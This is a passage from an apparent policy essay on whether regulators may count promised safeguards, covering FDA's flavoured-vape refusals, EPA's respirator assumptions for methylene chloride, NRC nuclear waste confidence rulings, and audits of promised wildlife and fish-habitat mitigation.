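FDA had said that a company's marketing plan would be an important factor in its decision, according to Convenience Store News' *FDA's Crackdown on Flavored Vapor Products Survives Supreme Court Challenge*. That was sensible, since companies use the plan to explain how they will keep minors away, for example by checking ages online or selling only through adult-only shops. In 2021 FDA refused more than a million applications for flavoured products, as the law firm Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025) recounts. It found that the companies had not shown that their flavours helped adult smokers enough, compared with tobacco-flavoured vapes,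 to justify their appeal to teenagers. It also disclosed that it had not evaluated the marketing plans "for the sake of efficiency".

FDA expected little from these plans because, it said, none it had reviewed so far proposed restrictions strong enough to offset the appeal of flavours to young people. In terms of the solvent tank formula, FDA thought e was low for every plan of this kind, so it did not matter whether a company sincerely meant to carry out its plan.

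The appeal to efficiency is less convincing. The million applications came from a few hundred companies, and one marketing plan can cover a company's whole product range, so a small team could have read the plans.

### What the Supreme Court left open

Vape companies sued around the country, and the appeals courts disagreed. In *Bidi Vapor v. FDA* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit set aside refusals because FDA had not looked at plans that it had described as important. Several other courts, including the D.C., Third and Fourth Circuits, upheld similar refusals. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that any mistake was harmless because the companies could point only to measures that FDA had already found inadequate in other companies' plans.

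The companies won their biggest victory in the Fifth Circuit's *Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2024), where the full court ruled ten to six for two makers of flavoured liquids. The majority faulted FDA for ignoring the makers' plans. It also accused FDA of a "surprise switcheroo" for telling companies to submit one kind of scientific evidence and then refusing them for not submitting another.

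In April 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously threw out that judgment in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*. Justice Alito rejected the switcheroo theory and found the refusals consistent enough with what FDA had told companies about evidence. According to SCOTUSblog's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*, the Court held only that the Fifth Circuit had used the wrong standard when it rejected FDA's claim that failing to consider the marketing plans was harmless. It did not hold that FDA was free to ignore the plans, so the companies did not clearly lose on that issue.

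The Fifth Circuit had come close to saying that a court must always send a decision back to the agency once it finds a mistake of this kind. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA’s Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes*, the justices explained that a court may let a decision stand if the agency's error clearly made no difference to its procedure or its conclusion. They sent the case back for the Fifth Circuit to apply that test. The Washington Legal Foundation, which had filed a brief against FDA, explains in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C* (2025) that the Fifth Circuit must decide whether FDA's failure to read these plans was harmless, given that FDA had refused other manufacturers after reading very similar ones.

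The harmless-error argument works well for ordinary promises. Suppose the law required a plan that prevents three quarters of the harm from a flavoured vape, and the best age-check plan FDA had ever read would prevent a fifth. Another plan of the same kind would fail even if the company carried it out perfectly, so sending the case back to FDA would waste time.

The argument doesn't work for a new kind of promise. If a company proposed a device that unlocks only after its owner proves their age, FDA could learn very little about how well the lock works from its experience with shop policies. Somebody also has to read a plan to find out whether it contains anything new. FDA relies on a comparison that its lawyers made only after it had refused the products. Judges normally distrust such comparisons because a lawyer defending a decision has an incentive to find the plans alike.

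Another harm, which a court deciding one case won't see, is that companies have little reason to spend money on better marketing plans if they learn that FDA puts the plans aside unread. If FDA read every plan and rejected nearly all of them, companies would at least learn how much better a plan has to be.

For now, the Supreme Court has made it easier for courts to excuse FDA's failure to read a company's plan, but it has not said that FDA may tell companies a safeguard matters and then refuse to consider it. The Eleventh Circuit's decision remains the companies' main precedent on that point.

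### Does the worker wear a respirator?

Chemical regulation raises a similar dispute, but here the regulator has to show the risk. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), America's main law on industrial chemicals, EPA first determines whether a chemical presents an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment, without considering costs. If it does, EPA must restrict the chemical enough to remove that risk. EPA judges the risk under the chemical's "conditions of use", which are the ways people are known or expected to make, use and dispose of it.

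Many of those people work with protective equipment such as gloves and respirators. This equipment is only partly a future safeguard, because some workers already wear respirators and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, requires employers to provide them in some circumstances. But EPA seldom knows how many workers wear respirators or whether the respirators fit. If EPA assumes that every worker wears one that fits, it is relying on thousands of employers to ensure this without checking that they do.

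EPA has changed its approach repeatedly. When it evaluated the first ten chemicals after Congress overhauled TSCA in 2016, it used professional judgment and available information to assume that workplaces had controls and workers followed them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*. In 2021 it stopped assuming that workers always wear protective equipment. It wrote this change into its regulations in *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024). In doing so, EPA acknowledged that many employers do protect their staff, according to *Final Rule Outlines Changes to EPA’s Risk Evaluation Process* (2024) from AIHA, a professional body for workplace health specialists.

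In September 2025, EPA proposed a change that would again let it assume in most circumstances that workers use protective equipment that meets the rules (Mondaq, *EPA to Revise TSCA Risk Evaluation Framework for Existing Chemicals in 2026*). A research programme at the University of California, San Francisco asked EPA instead to prohibit any consideration of protective equipment in its risk evaluations (UCSF PRHE, 2025). Congress may also act, since committees in both houses had drafted TSCA legislation by mid-2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update*.

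### Twenty minutes without a mask

Methylene chloride is a solvent used to strip paint, remove grease and make other chemicals. Its vapour can kill quickly in a closed room, and long exposure can damage the liver. EPA's June 2020 evaluation covered 53 uses and found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of them (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride*).

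Environmental groups and unions sued over the evaluation. NRDC's *Neighbors for Environmental Justice, et al. v. EPA, et al. (Methylene Chloride)* describes how EPA then reviewed its determination and in November 2022 found that the chemical as a whole presents an unreasonable risk. Once EPA stopped assuming that workers wore respirators, it counted 52 of the 53 uses as contributing to that risk, so the assumption had decided the result for five uses. EPA had found a danger in most of the others even with the assumption, partly because consumers stripping furniture at home have no employer to provide respirators.

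The assumption can be decisive because EPA's and OSHA's exposure limits differ widely. EPA's 2024 rule for methylene chloride limits workers' exposure to an average of 2 parts per million (ppm) over eight hours and 16 ppm over any 15 minutes. OSHA's limits are 25 ppm over eight hours and 125 ppm over a similar short period, according to Jones (2026), in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*.

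Suppose the air in a workshop contains 25 ppm, the most that OSHA allows. OSHA credits a basic hood with its own air supply with cutting exposure by a factor of 25. A worker who wears one for part of the day breathes a weighted average of 25 ppm and 1 ppm:

| Share of the shift with the hood on | Average exposure | Compared with EPA's 2 ppm limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 ppm | 12.5 times the limit |
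| 90 percent | 3.4 ppm | 1.7 times the limit |
| All of it | 1 ppm | Half the limit |

To keep average exposure within 2 ppm, the worker has to wear the hood for about 96 percent of the shift, which allows only 20 minutes without it in an eight-hour day. An official would find the workshop safe by a wide margin when assuming perfect use, but dangerous when assuming 90 percent use, which most people would call good compliance.

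OSHA's rules do not ensure that workers will wear respirators. An employer generally has to provide them only when exposure exceeds OSHA's own limits. If the air contains 20 ppm, the employer can obey every OSHA rule without giving anyone a respirator, and the workers will breathe ten times the level that EPA considered safe. EPA therefore needs evidence that workers wear respirators, beyond evidence that employers follow the law.

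### The court rejects the opposite assumption

The Fifth Circuit, which had ruled for the vape companies, reviewed the methylene chloride rule in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*. The rule banned 40 of the 53 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict controls. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, business groups complained that EPA's approach left out workplace practices that reduce risk. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025) reported that EPA told the court it was reconsidering two of its legal positions and would not defend them at the hearing.

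On 15 September 2026 the judges struck down the rule and the risk determination behind it. They held that TSCA requires EPA to judge each use separately, and that EPA had no substantial evidence for assuming that workers wear no protective equipment. As Jones describes the ruling, the assumption also conflicted with EPA's past practice and with OSHA's standards. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson 2026) adds that "substantial evidence" is a stricter standard than courts apply to most agencies, and that EPA may not play down information in its files without a robust justification.

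The judges had a point. The assumption that nobody wears a respirator poorly describes a large chemical plant with safety staff and supplied-air equipment, and EPA should use what it knows about such plants.

But the evidence also shows that not everyone is protected. When EPA announced the 2024 rule, it said that methylene chloride had killed at least 88 people since 1980, mostly workers refinishing bathtubs or stripping paint. Some were fully trained and wearing protective equipment. OSHA's rules also do not cover the self-employed, and a person who refinishes bathtubs alone has no safety manager. The difference between that person's situation and a chemical plant worker's is a good reason to judge each use separately, as the court wanted, with its own figure for respirator use.

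The ruling therefore gives little support to EPA's 2025 proposal. If EPA needs evidence to assume that workers go without respirators, it should also need evidence to assume that they wear them. A new evaluation that relies on perfect respirator use would invite a union lawsuit based on the argument that industry made in *East Fork*.

If EPA counts respirators that employers would provide only because of a TSCA rule, it creates the same loop as the planned leak detectors did. Counting the respirators that OSHA already requires avoids the loop, because workers will go on wearing them whether or not EPA finds a risk.

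EPA's 2026 evaluation of ethylene dichloride (EDC), an industrial chemical, leaves any new respirator requirements until after the risk finding. According to the National Law Review, EPA will follow the evaluation with a rule on the 15 uses that drive the risk to workers, and the rule will set exposure limits and require engineering controls and protective equipment where appropriate.

### When Congress tells EPA to count future controls

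Power plants are a rare case in which Congress itself dealt with controls that did not exist yet. In 1990 it ordered EPA to regulate toxic air pollutants such as mercury from most large industrial sources. It treated power plants differently because a new acid rain programme in the same law would make them cut sulphur dioxide emissions. The equipment for that would probably catch some mercury too, though nobody knew how much.

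Section 112(n)(1)(A) of the Clean Air Act required EPA to study the health hazards it could reasonably anticipate from power plants' toxic emissions "after imposition of the requirements of this chapter", meaning the rest of the Act. EPA was to regulate those emissions only if it found, after considering the study, that regulation was "appropriate and necessary".

This is a legal instruction to estimate residual risk. In the tank formula, Congress set q at 1 for the Act's other requirements and left EPA to work out e. The instruction is narrow and does not mention a power company's voluntary plans or adaptation by the public. People take in most of their mercury by eating fish, but the section does not direct EPA to assume that they will eat less fish.

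Defenders of the 2009 climate finding can use this wording to argue that Congress presumably did not want EPA to count future controls under section 202(a). Congress wrote "after imposition" when it wanted EPA to count such controls on power plants, but it wrote nothing similar in section 202(a). Judges often reason this way about differences between two parts of one statute. In the Endangered Species Act, Congress also spelled out what it wanted officials to count, with its instruction about efforts "being made".

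The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Congress wrote the present test in section 202(a) in 1977 and the power plant study provision in 1990, and a difference in wording means less when different legislators chose the words thirteen years apart. Congress may also have added the phrase in 1990 to settle how EPA should treat one programme, without thinking about pollutants from cars. A critic of the finding could argue that, by requiring the study, Congress showed it thought EPA able to forecast the effect of future controls. That would weaken EPA's 2009 claim that such forecasts lay outside its competence, but it would not show that section 202(a) calls for one. Forecasting what scrubbers will do at a few hundred power plants is also far easier than forecasting how a whole country will adapt.

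Setting q at 1 also turned out to be risky. In 2000 EPA found that regulating power plants' toxic emissions was appropriate and necessary. In 2005 it reversed itself, largely because it expected two other rules to deal with the mercury. One limited the pollution that drifts across state borders in the eastern United States, and the other let power companies trade permits to emit mercury. In February 2008 the D.C. Circuit threw out the reversal because EPA had skipped a required procedure, and it threw out the mercury trading rule as a result. In July, within three and a half years of the reversal, the same court struck down the rule on drifting pollution, although it later let that rule stay in force until EPA could replace it.

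### What *Michigan v. EPA* decided

EPA renewed its finding in 2012 and set limits on power plants' toxic emissions. It considered regulation "appropriate" because the emissions were harmful and equipment could reduce them, and "necessary" because the Act's other requirements would not remove the danger. It said costs were irrelevant to the finding and that it would consider them when it wrote the standards.

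In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that EPA acted unreasonably when it treated cost as irrelevant to deciding whether to regulate power plants' toxic emissions. EPA had estimated that the rule would cost $9.6 billion a year, and that cutting the toxic pollutants themselves would bring $4 million to $6 million a year in benefits it could put a price on. Justice Scalia wrote that "appropriate" is a broad word that naturally includes some attention to cost. He compared EPA to a person who decides that it is appropriate to buy a Ferrari without thinking about the price, because he plans to consider cost later when choosing the sound system.

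Scalia, writing for the Court, relied on the word "appropriate" to hold that EPA could not postpone the question of cost to the second step. He contrasted the case with an earlier one in which Congress had told EPA to set air quality standards on the basis of public health. Where Congress names a factor that does not include cost, he wrote, courts should not normally read cost into it. "Endanger public health or welfare" is much closer to that health standard than to "appropriate and necessary", so the case is less of a problem than it looks for anyone who wants to keep the finding separate from the response.

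In *Michigan*, the Court did not require a formal comparison of costs and benefits or say how much cost would be too much. It also did not decide whether EPA could count the rule's side benefits, mainly from reducing soot, which EPA had valued at tens of billions of dollars. Nobody had asked the justices whether an agency may count promised safeguards under a statute that does not mention them. Citing *Michigan* for the view that EPA must consider adaptation extends a ruling about cost to every consequence of a decision.

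### Considering a promise and believing it

A regulator with a duty to consider a safeguard must look at it, estimate how much it will help, and explain the estimate. It can do all this and conclude that the safeguard will help very little. The companies in *Wages and White Lion* had a good claim that FDA should consider their plans in this way, but no claim that it had to lower its estimate of the risk because they had made promises. If FDA had read the plans and explained why age checks in shops would not keep flavoured vapes away from teenagers, the companies could have challenged its reasons, but they could not have complained that it ignored the plans.

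The power plant study is the closest example of a regulator being required to count on future mitigation, but Congress asked EPA to assume only that the Clean Air Act's other requirements would take effect. EPA still had to work out how much mercury the plants would emit after that.

Judges can blur this distinction when they review an agency's explanation. If a court keeps rejecting an agency's reasons for doubting a plan, the agency will eventually find it easier to accept the plan. The 2015 prairie-chicken ruling poses that danger. A court can avoid it by asking whether the agency addressed the best evidence for the safeguard, and letting the agency decide how much weight that evidence deserves.

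Evidence is often scarce, and the result then depends on who has the burden of proof. A vape company must show that its product is appropriate for public health, so if nobody knows whether its age checks work, the company loses. Under TSCA, EPA must support its finding, so it lost when it could not show that workers go without respirators. Neither outcome is much evidence of how safe the product is. EPA can gather more evidence, because TSCA lets it require manufacturers to report what they know about how many workers are exposed and how heavily. With figures on respirator use from paint strippers, laboratories and chemical plants, it could base the credit it gives each use of a chemical on how often workers there wear respirators.

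## Can a regulator rely on a solution that does not exist yet?

EPA can find out how often workers wear respirators because respirators already exist. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had a harder problem because for decades it licensed American reactors on the expectation that somebody would build a permanent repository for their waste deep underground. As of 2026, the United States still has none.

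Uranium fuel stops producing power efficiently after four to six years in a reactor. By then it is hot, and so radioactive that it can kill a person standing nearby within minutes. It stays dangerous for thousands of years. Operators keep this spent fuel in deep pools of water for at least five years and can then move it into dry casks, which are large steel and concrete containers. Officials have always described this storage as temporary.

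### Two plants run out of room

The companies that built most early American reactors expected to ship the fuel away once it had cooled, so they built small storage pools. Some of the fuel was supposed to be reprocessed to recover usable uranium and plutonium. But in 1977 President Carter suspended commercial reprocessing because he feared it would spread plutonium. The Vermont Yankee plant would have had to close in August 1978 because its pool was filling up, and the two reactors at Prairie Island in Minnesota would have followed by the next spring. Both operators asked the NRC to let them pack the fuel more tightly. Vermont Yankee's operator wanted to fit 2,000 bundles of fuel rods into a pool meant for 600.

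The NRC's staff found the new racks safe but did not consider what would happen if the fuel still had nowhere to go when the plants' licences expired, between 2007 and 2009. An NRC appeal board thought it could presume that a repository would exist by then, because the Commission had declared in 1977 that nuclear waste "can and will in due course be disposed of safely". The Commission had made that statement while rejecting a petition from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, and had held no hearing to test it.

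Minnesota's pollution agency and a New England environmental group took the matter to the D.C. Circuit. In *State of Minnesota v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Judge Leventhal (1979) accepted that the NRC could answer the question for all plants at once and that its answer could only be a prediction, but he required a proper basis for that prediction. He sent the case back for the NRC to consider whether there was reasonable assurance that an off-site solution would be available by 2007–09 and, if not, whether there was reasonable assurance that the fuel could stay safely at the plants. The plants kept their permission to use the new racks in the meantime, since they would otherwise have had to shut down.

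The second question required the NRC to consider what would happen if the repository was late. In a footnote, Leventhal quoted an earlier opinion by his colleague Judge Tamm, who had warned against "reckless decisions to mortgage the future for the present" in the hope that technology would later solve the problems they created.

### The date keeps moving

The NRC answered in 1984 with the first of its "waste confidence" decisions, whose history the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2014) recounts. It found reasonable assurance that a repository would be available by 2007–2009, and that fuel could stay safely at a plant for at least 30 years after its licence expired. It attached a finding of no significant impact, so it no longer had to study the question each time it licensed a reactor. It then revisited the forecast three times:

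| Decision | When the NRC expected a repository | How long fuel could safely stay after a reactor's licensed life |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 2007–2009 | At least 30 years |
| 1990 | By 2025 | At least 30 years |
| 1999 | By 2025 (no change) | At least 30 years |
| 2010 | "When necessary" | At least 60 years |

The NRC's first forecast exactly matched the expiry dates in the Minnesota case. This doesn't prove that the NRC worked backwards from the deadline, but a forecast based only on geology and construction schedules would have been unlikely to produce those years. Between 1984 and 1990, the NRC pushed the expected date back by 16 years.

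In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site the government could consider for a nuclear waste repository. In 2008 the Department of Energy applied for permission to build it, then withdrew the application in 2010 after a change of administration. That December the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped predicting when a repository would be available.

Nobody can show that a forecast of a repository "when necessary" is wrong until storage at the plants has become unsafe, which is too late. When the NRC raised the period of safe storage from 30 years to 60, it also postponed the date when a repository would become necessary. The government could therefore go decades without progress on a repository and still not contradict either finding.

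The NRC, like the solvent tank's owner, stood to gain from sounding confident. In 1977 it had said that it would not continue licensing reactors without reasonable confidence in safe disposal. Without that confidence, it would have had to stop licensing or break its word.

### What the judges rejected in 2012

Four states, the Prairie Island Indian Community and several environmental groups challenged the 2010 decision and won. In *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Judge Sentelle (2012) first rejected the NRC's claim that its decision needed no environmental review of its own because it did not license anything. He reasoned that the decision settled a question for every future licence, and nobody could reopen that question when a particular plant applied. NEPA therefore required either a full environmental impact statement or a properly supported finding of no significant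 impact.

The judges openly doubted that politicians would ever agree on a site, but they did not rule on whether the NRC's forecast was reasonable. Even accepting its "reasonable assurance" that a repository would be built, they found that a real chance of failure remained. An agency may ignore the consequences of a failure only if the failure is so "remote and speculative" that its probability is effectively zero, and the NRC had not shown that. The NRC therefore had to examine what would happen if nobody built a repository.

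This reasoning is attractive because the judges did not have to estimate q, the chance that the solution arrives. Unless q is practically 1, the agency has to look at the other outcome too. In terms of the tank example, the NRC had in effect reported the 2 injuries a year expected with the detectors and left out the 20 expected without them. It pointed to Table S-3, a table of the environmental effects of nuclear fuel, but it had compiled that table assuming a repository would exist.

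The next dispute was about leaks. The NRC admitted that radioactive water from several pools had contaminated groundwater, but said the near-term health effects had been negligible. Sentelle replied that this was very little evidence about future leaks. The NRC wanted to approve another 30 years of storage, so it had to study those years. It also had to rule out the possibility that the earlier leaks were harmless only because of where they happened, or through "sheer luck".

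Luck is a serious possibility when there are only a few cases. If one leak in four did serious harm, there would be about a 24 percent chance that none of five leaks did.

The NRC also cited its own inspections and improvements to the pools that a task force had recommended. The judges said that the improvements were untested, and that citing the inspections amounted to arguing that pools would not leak because the NRC was "on duty".

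Fuel in a pool can catch fire if it loses its water and becomes exposed to air. The NRC had studied the probability of such fires in some depth and found it very low. It concluded, without examining the consequences, that they could not be serious enough to outweigh the low probability. Suppose the chance of a fire is 1 in 100,000 a year. If a fire would kill 100 people, that is one expected death every thousand years, but if it would kill 100,000, it is one every year. The risk therefore cannot be judged from the low probability alone. The same court had made a similar point about leaded petrol in *Ethyl*.

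The judges rejected one of the challengers' arguments, that the NRC needed a full statement unless the risk of fire was remote and speculative. They held that an agency may still find the overall risk insignificant after weighing the probability and consequences together.

### How far judges defer to a forecast

The NRC had won an earlier case. When it compiled Table S-3, it assumed that a repository in a bed of salt would release nothing once it was sealed. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, Justice O'Connor (1983) upheld this "zero release" assumption for a unanimous Supreme Court. She gave three reasons. The NRC had made the assumption for a limited purpose, and was not using it to choose a site or a method of disposal. It had also overestimated other releases in the same table, for instance by assuming that all the radioactive gases in the fuel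 would escape before the repository closed. And it was making predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science", where judges must generally be most deferential.

The NRC could assume a perfect repository in 1983 but could not assume any repository in 2012, mainly because its staff had already modelled a failure for Table S-3. They traced how contaminated water would flow out of a broken repository and found the consequences insignificant. In the 2010 decision, the NRC had not examined failure at all, so the judges had no analysis to defer to.

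The two predictions also need different expertise. Geologists can study whether salt will hold buried waste, which is a question about e, how well a measure works. Nuclear engineers have no special insight into whether a state will accept the waste, which is a question about q. In 2012 the judges left open whether the NRC's political forecasts deserve deference.

Under these cases, NEPA lets an agency rely on a predicted solution if it also analyses what would happen if the solution failed. The agency may skip that analysis only if the chance of failure is effectively zero. This rule is far looser than the CJEU's approach to Dutch nitrogen permits, which gave no weight to uncertain future benefits. It also doesn't make anyone safer by itself, since NEPA would still let the agency license the reactor. But it is a sensible minimum for anyone who relies on a measure that does not exist yet,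 including AI developers whose plans depend on safeguards they have not yet developed.

### Looking after the waste forever

After losing in court in 2012, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing final licences that depended on the rejected decision. Two years later it published a full statement and a new rule, and lifted the suspension. It also changed the name from "waste confidence" to "continued storage" after near-unanimous public comment.

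For the new rule, the NRC analysed three cases. In the first, which it thought most likely, a repository opens within 60 years of the end of a reactor's licensed life. In the second it opens within 160 years, and in the third it never opens. For a reactor licensed until 2050, nobody could know before 2110 that the NRC's forecast of the first case was wrong. But the NRC no longer needed that forecast to be right, because it had also analysed the other two cases.

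It rated nearly all the effects of the third case, keeping fuel at reactor sites forever, as "small". The exceptions were non-radioactive waste from rebuilding the storage facilities and possible damage to historic and cultural sites.

These ratings depend on the NRC's assumption that operators would empty the pools within 60 years, then replace the casks and rebuild the storage facilities about once a century. The NRC also assumed that government would keep regulating them. So for the case where the first solution fails, the NRC relied on a second future measure, permanent maintenance, and set its q at 1.

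Even very reliable institutions may fail to maintain the casks for thousands of years. If there is a 99 percent chance that people maintain them through any given century, the chance that they do so for 1,000 years is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. Over 10,000 years it falls to 37 percent.

States and environmental groups challenged these assumptions in *State of New York v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016). Sentelle again wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion, but this time the NRC won. The evidence that operators would empty the pools in time was strong. NRC regulations already required it, casks cost less to run than pools, and operators of closed plants had generally finished within the 60 years. The judges also accepted replacing the casks once a century as a cautious estimate, since the NRC expected them to last longer.

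The assumption about institutions had much less support. The NRC conceded that the consequences of losing control of the waste would be "catastrophic" but called the probability "remote", partly because storage sites are "highly visible" and the government was unlikely to abandon them. The judges found the assumption "both reasonable and necessary" and added that it made the foreseeable effects easier to assess.

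That last reason is weak, because an assumption can be convenient and still be false. The visibility of the sites is also better evidence about the next fifty years than about the next five thousand. But the challengers' position was weakened by the fuel that plants have already produced. Refusing new licences would not remove it, so a collapse of government would be catastrophic either way, and what matters is how much worse one more reactor would make it. The NRC had also identified the failure, described how bad it would be and explained why it thought it unlikely, which is roughly what the court had demanded in 2012. But an agency can meet that demand and still replace the optimistic assumption that a repository will be built with another, that caretakers will keep looking after the fuel.

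The judges were deferential on other points as well. They let the NRC discuss the chance of never getting a repository without quantifying it. They also accepted a study of pool fires that relied on earthquake data covering only about 70 percent of reactor sites, although the NRC admitted that its figures were not a worst case. After *Seven County*, judges would probably be at least as lenient about the depth of such an analysis.

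### No repository in 2026

The deadline in the NRC's 1990 forecast passed at the end of 2025 without a repository. By then, the federal government had paid reactor owners $12.2 billion for not taking their fuel as agreed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites in the United States* (2026). Nuclear waste is stored at 80 sites, 26 of which no longer have a working reactor.

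Joule Post's *95,000 Tons of Spent Nuclear Fuel Sit in Pools and Casks* (2026) reports about 95,000 metric tons of spent fuel and projects 180,000 by the time today's reactors retire. Yucca Mountain could not legally take even the present amount, because the law caps it at 70,000. Finland licensed the world's first permanent repository in October 2026 but has not opened it yet.

The Yucca Mountain project appears nearly abandoned. Congress refused to fund its revival for the 2018, 2019 and 2020 budget years, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that nobody has requested money for it since. In August, Portuondo (2026) reported in *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal* that Nevada's senators would introduce a bill to rule the site out permanently, in line with the Trump administration's plans.

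The administration has instead signed memoranda with Idaho, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Tennessee and Utah for "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which could combine waste disposal with work such as enriching uranium. Twenty-six states applied, according to SAN's *The US has a nuclear waste problem*. Their interest is a real change, since a federal review warned in 1979 that local resistance might be harder to overcome than the remaining technical problems. But the states were also bidding for jobs and federal help with nuclear power, and a memorandum is only an early step toward a working repository. By 2008 the Department of Energy had applied to build a repository at a site chosen by Congress, and that project still failed. Under the 2014 rule, the NRC can keep licensing reactors even if the campuses never take any waste, because it has already analysed indefinite storage.

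## How often does promised mitigation arrive and work?

To estimate how often promised measures arrive (q in the tank formula) and how much harm they prevent (e), someone has to check every promise on a list, including the ones that worked. Famous failures, such as the missing nuclear waste repository, are a poor sample because nobody sues over a measure that succeeds, such as a silt fence that goes up on time and holds back the silt.

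Few people have measured how often promised mitigation arrives and works. The best evidence on whether it arrives (q) comes from housing estates, wetlands and rivers, where an auditor can compare the plan with what was done. Much of the evidence on how well it works (e) comes from climate adaptation, and economists disagree about what that evidence shows.

### Looking for bat boxes

English councils often require housebuilders to add features for wildlife as legally binding conditions of planning permission. In summer 2024, Chapman, Tait and Postlethwaite checked whether these features existed on 42 finished estates in five council areas (*Lost Nature*, 2024). They collected the plans for each estate, walked every street, inspected every tree in public open space and searched the houses for bird and bat boxes. They found 53 percent of the promised features, or 34 percent excluding trees.

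| Feature | Promised | In place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ponds | 36 | 25.5 | 71% |
| Trees | 4,654 | 2,820 | 61% |
| Native hedges | 126 | 66 | 52% |
| Wildflower grassland | 194 | 79 | 41% |
| Bird and bat boxes | 868 | 221 | 25% |
| Gaps in fences for hedgehogs | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| Insect boxes | 12 | 0 | 0% |

The totals depend heavily on what one counts. A bat box counts as much as a whole meadow, and bird and bat boxes make up more than half of the items other than trees. Excluding trees and these boxes, about 44 percent of the items are in place.

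Wild Justice, an environmental campaign group, commissioned the audit, which had not yet been peer reviewed when the auditors described it in the University of Oxford's *Property developers installing as few as half of promised ecological features*. The estates were not a random sample, since the auditors needed councils that published all the documents. The audit could therefore overstate how many promised features developers deliver, because councils with good records may also be better at enforcement. Where a meadow was missing, the auditors sometimes could not tell whether the developer had never sown it or a contractor had since destroyed it by mowing.

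The audits also checked whether features were present, not their value, so an estate with an unambitious plan could score well. Some of the features counted were of little use to wildlife. On one estate, the bird boxes were upside down. On another, the developer did not fence off a pond meant for amphibians, and somebody introduced predatory goldfish. The date of an audit matters too. At one site in the north, many young trees that looked healthy in April were dead by August.

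Individual estates scored from 0 to 95 percent. The estate that scored 0 was supposed to have three bat boxes to replace a roost in a building the developer had demolished. Neither the size of the estate nor the type of developer made a significant difference, and estates by the same housebuilder could score very differently.

Chapman and colleagues mainly blame weak enforcement. Most council enforcement teams only have time to respond to complaints, and few of their staff can tell one seed mix from another. This explanation is plausible, but the audit could not test it because it had no group of well-inspected estates for comparison. Maidstone Council hired an officer to check landscaping and wildlife conditions, and after two years he was starting his first prosecutions, over dozens of dead trees. Nobody has measured whether Maidstone's developers now deliver more of the mitigation they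 promised.

Some failures probably happen because bat boxes that go inside a wall often appear on different drawings from the ones the bricklayers use. Adding the boxes to the bricklayers' drawings would cost less than prosecution.

Since early 2024, most new developments in England have had to leave a site with 10 percent more biodiversity value than before, as measured by an official formula. Chapman and colleagues did not audit any estates under this rule, but councils will secure much of the new habitat with the same kind of planning condition used on the estates they did audit. Suppose a field is worth 100 units and construction destroys 60 of them. The developer must create 70 new units to reach 110. If only 53 percent of those appear, the field ends up with about 77 units, a 23 percent loss instead of the promised 10 percent gain. Researchers gave a similar warning in an open letter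 before the rule took effect, according to *How England got to mandatory biodiversity net gain*.

Planning authorities have little money for checking. The government gave each one either £26,807 or £43,467 in 2023–24 to prepare for the biodiversity net gain rule, according to the National Audit Office's *Implementing statutory biodiversity net gain* (2024). That would pay for one member of staff at most. A year after the rule began, IES's *BNG in practice* (2025) reported that many authorities were struggling with the extra work.

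### Replacing wetlands and fish habitat

North American regulators have a longer record with such promises. They often let a developer fill a wetland or damage a stream in return for creating habitat elsewhere. In *Effectiveness of Compensatory Wetland Mitigation in Massachusetts, USA*, Brown and Veneman (2001) examined 114 of these projects and found that more than half broke the state's rules. In about a fifth of the projects, nobody had tried to build the new wetland.

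Quigley and Harper (2006) ran two field studies in Canada, where the law then required developers to compensate for damage to fish habitat. For *Compliance with Canada's Fisheries Act*, they visited 52 projects and compared the area of habitat lost with the area created. About two thirds of the projects lost habitat overall, and 31 percent gained some. Developers often damaged more habitat than their permits allowed, created less than they had promised, or both.

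Their second study, *Effectiveness of Fish Habitat Compensation in Canada in Achieving No Net Loss*, is more useful for estimating e because they measured what lived in the water and along the banks at 16 sites. The new habitat was less productive than the habitat it replaced at 63 percent of the sites, about as productive at 25 percent, and more productive at 12 percent. Sixteen sites is a small sample, but creating much more habitat than was destroyed seems to help. Developers had created on average 4.8 times the area they destroyed at sites with a net gain, but only 0.7 times at sites that failed. Quigley and Harper calculated that even creating twice the lost area would not have been enough at every site.

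Official compliance records can look much better than this. *Fish Habitat Compensation in Eeyou Istchee* describes how Canadian officials judged projects in Cree territory in northern Quebec. They mainly asked whether a new culvert or spawning ground stayed stable, and usually monitored it for only one to three years. They counted a spawning ground as usable if any spawning fish or eggs turned up. If a bank kept eroding, the developer could still count as compliant by trying to fix it and recording the attempt. An agency that took q from those records would be measuring effort and paperwork. Officials did monitor several artificial spawning grounds for more than ten years, long enough to notice some slow failures.

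### Comparing hot places with cool ones

Nobody can audit adaptation to climate change in this way because there is no list of promises to check, so economists infer it from how much damage the weather does. One approach compares places. If a 35°C day kills fewer people in a hot city than in a cool one, residents of the hot city have presumably adapted, and the cool city may do the same as it warms.

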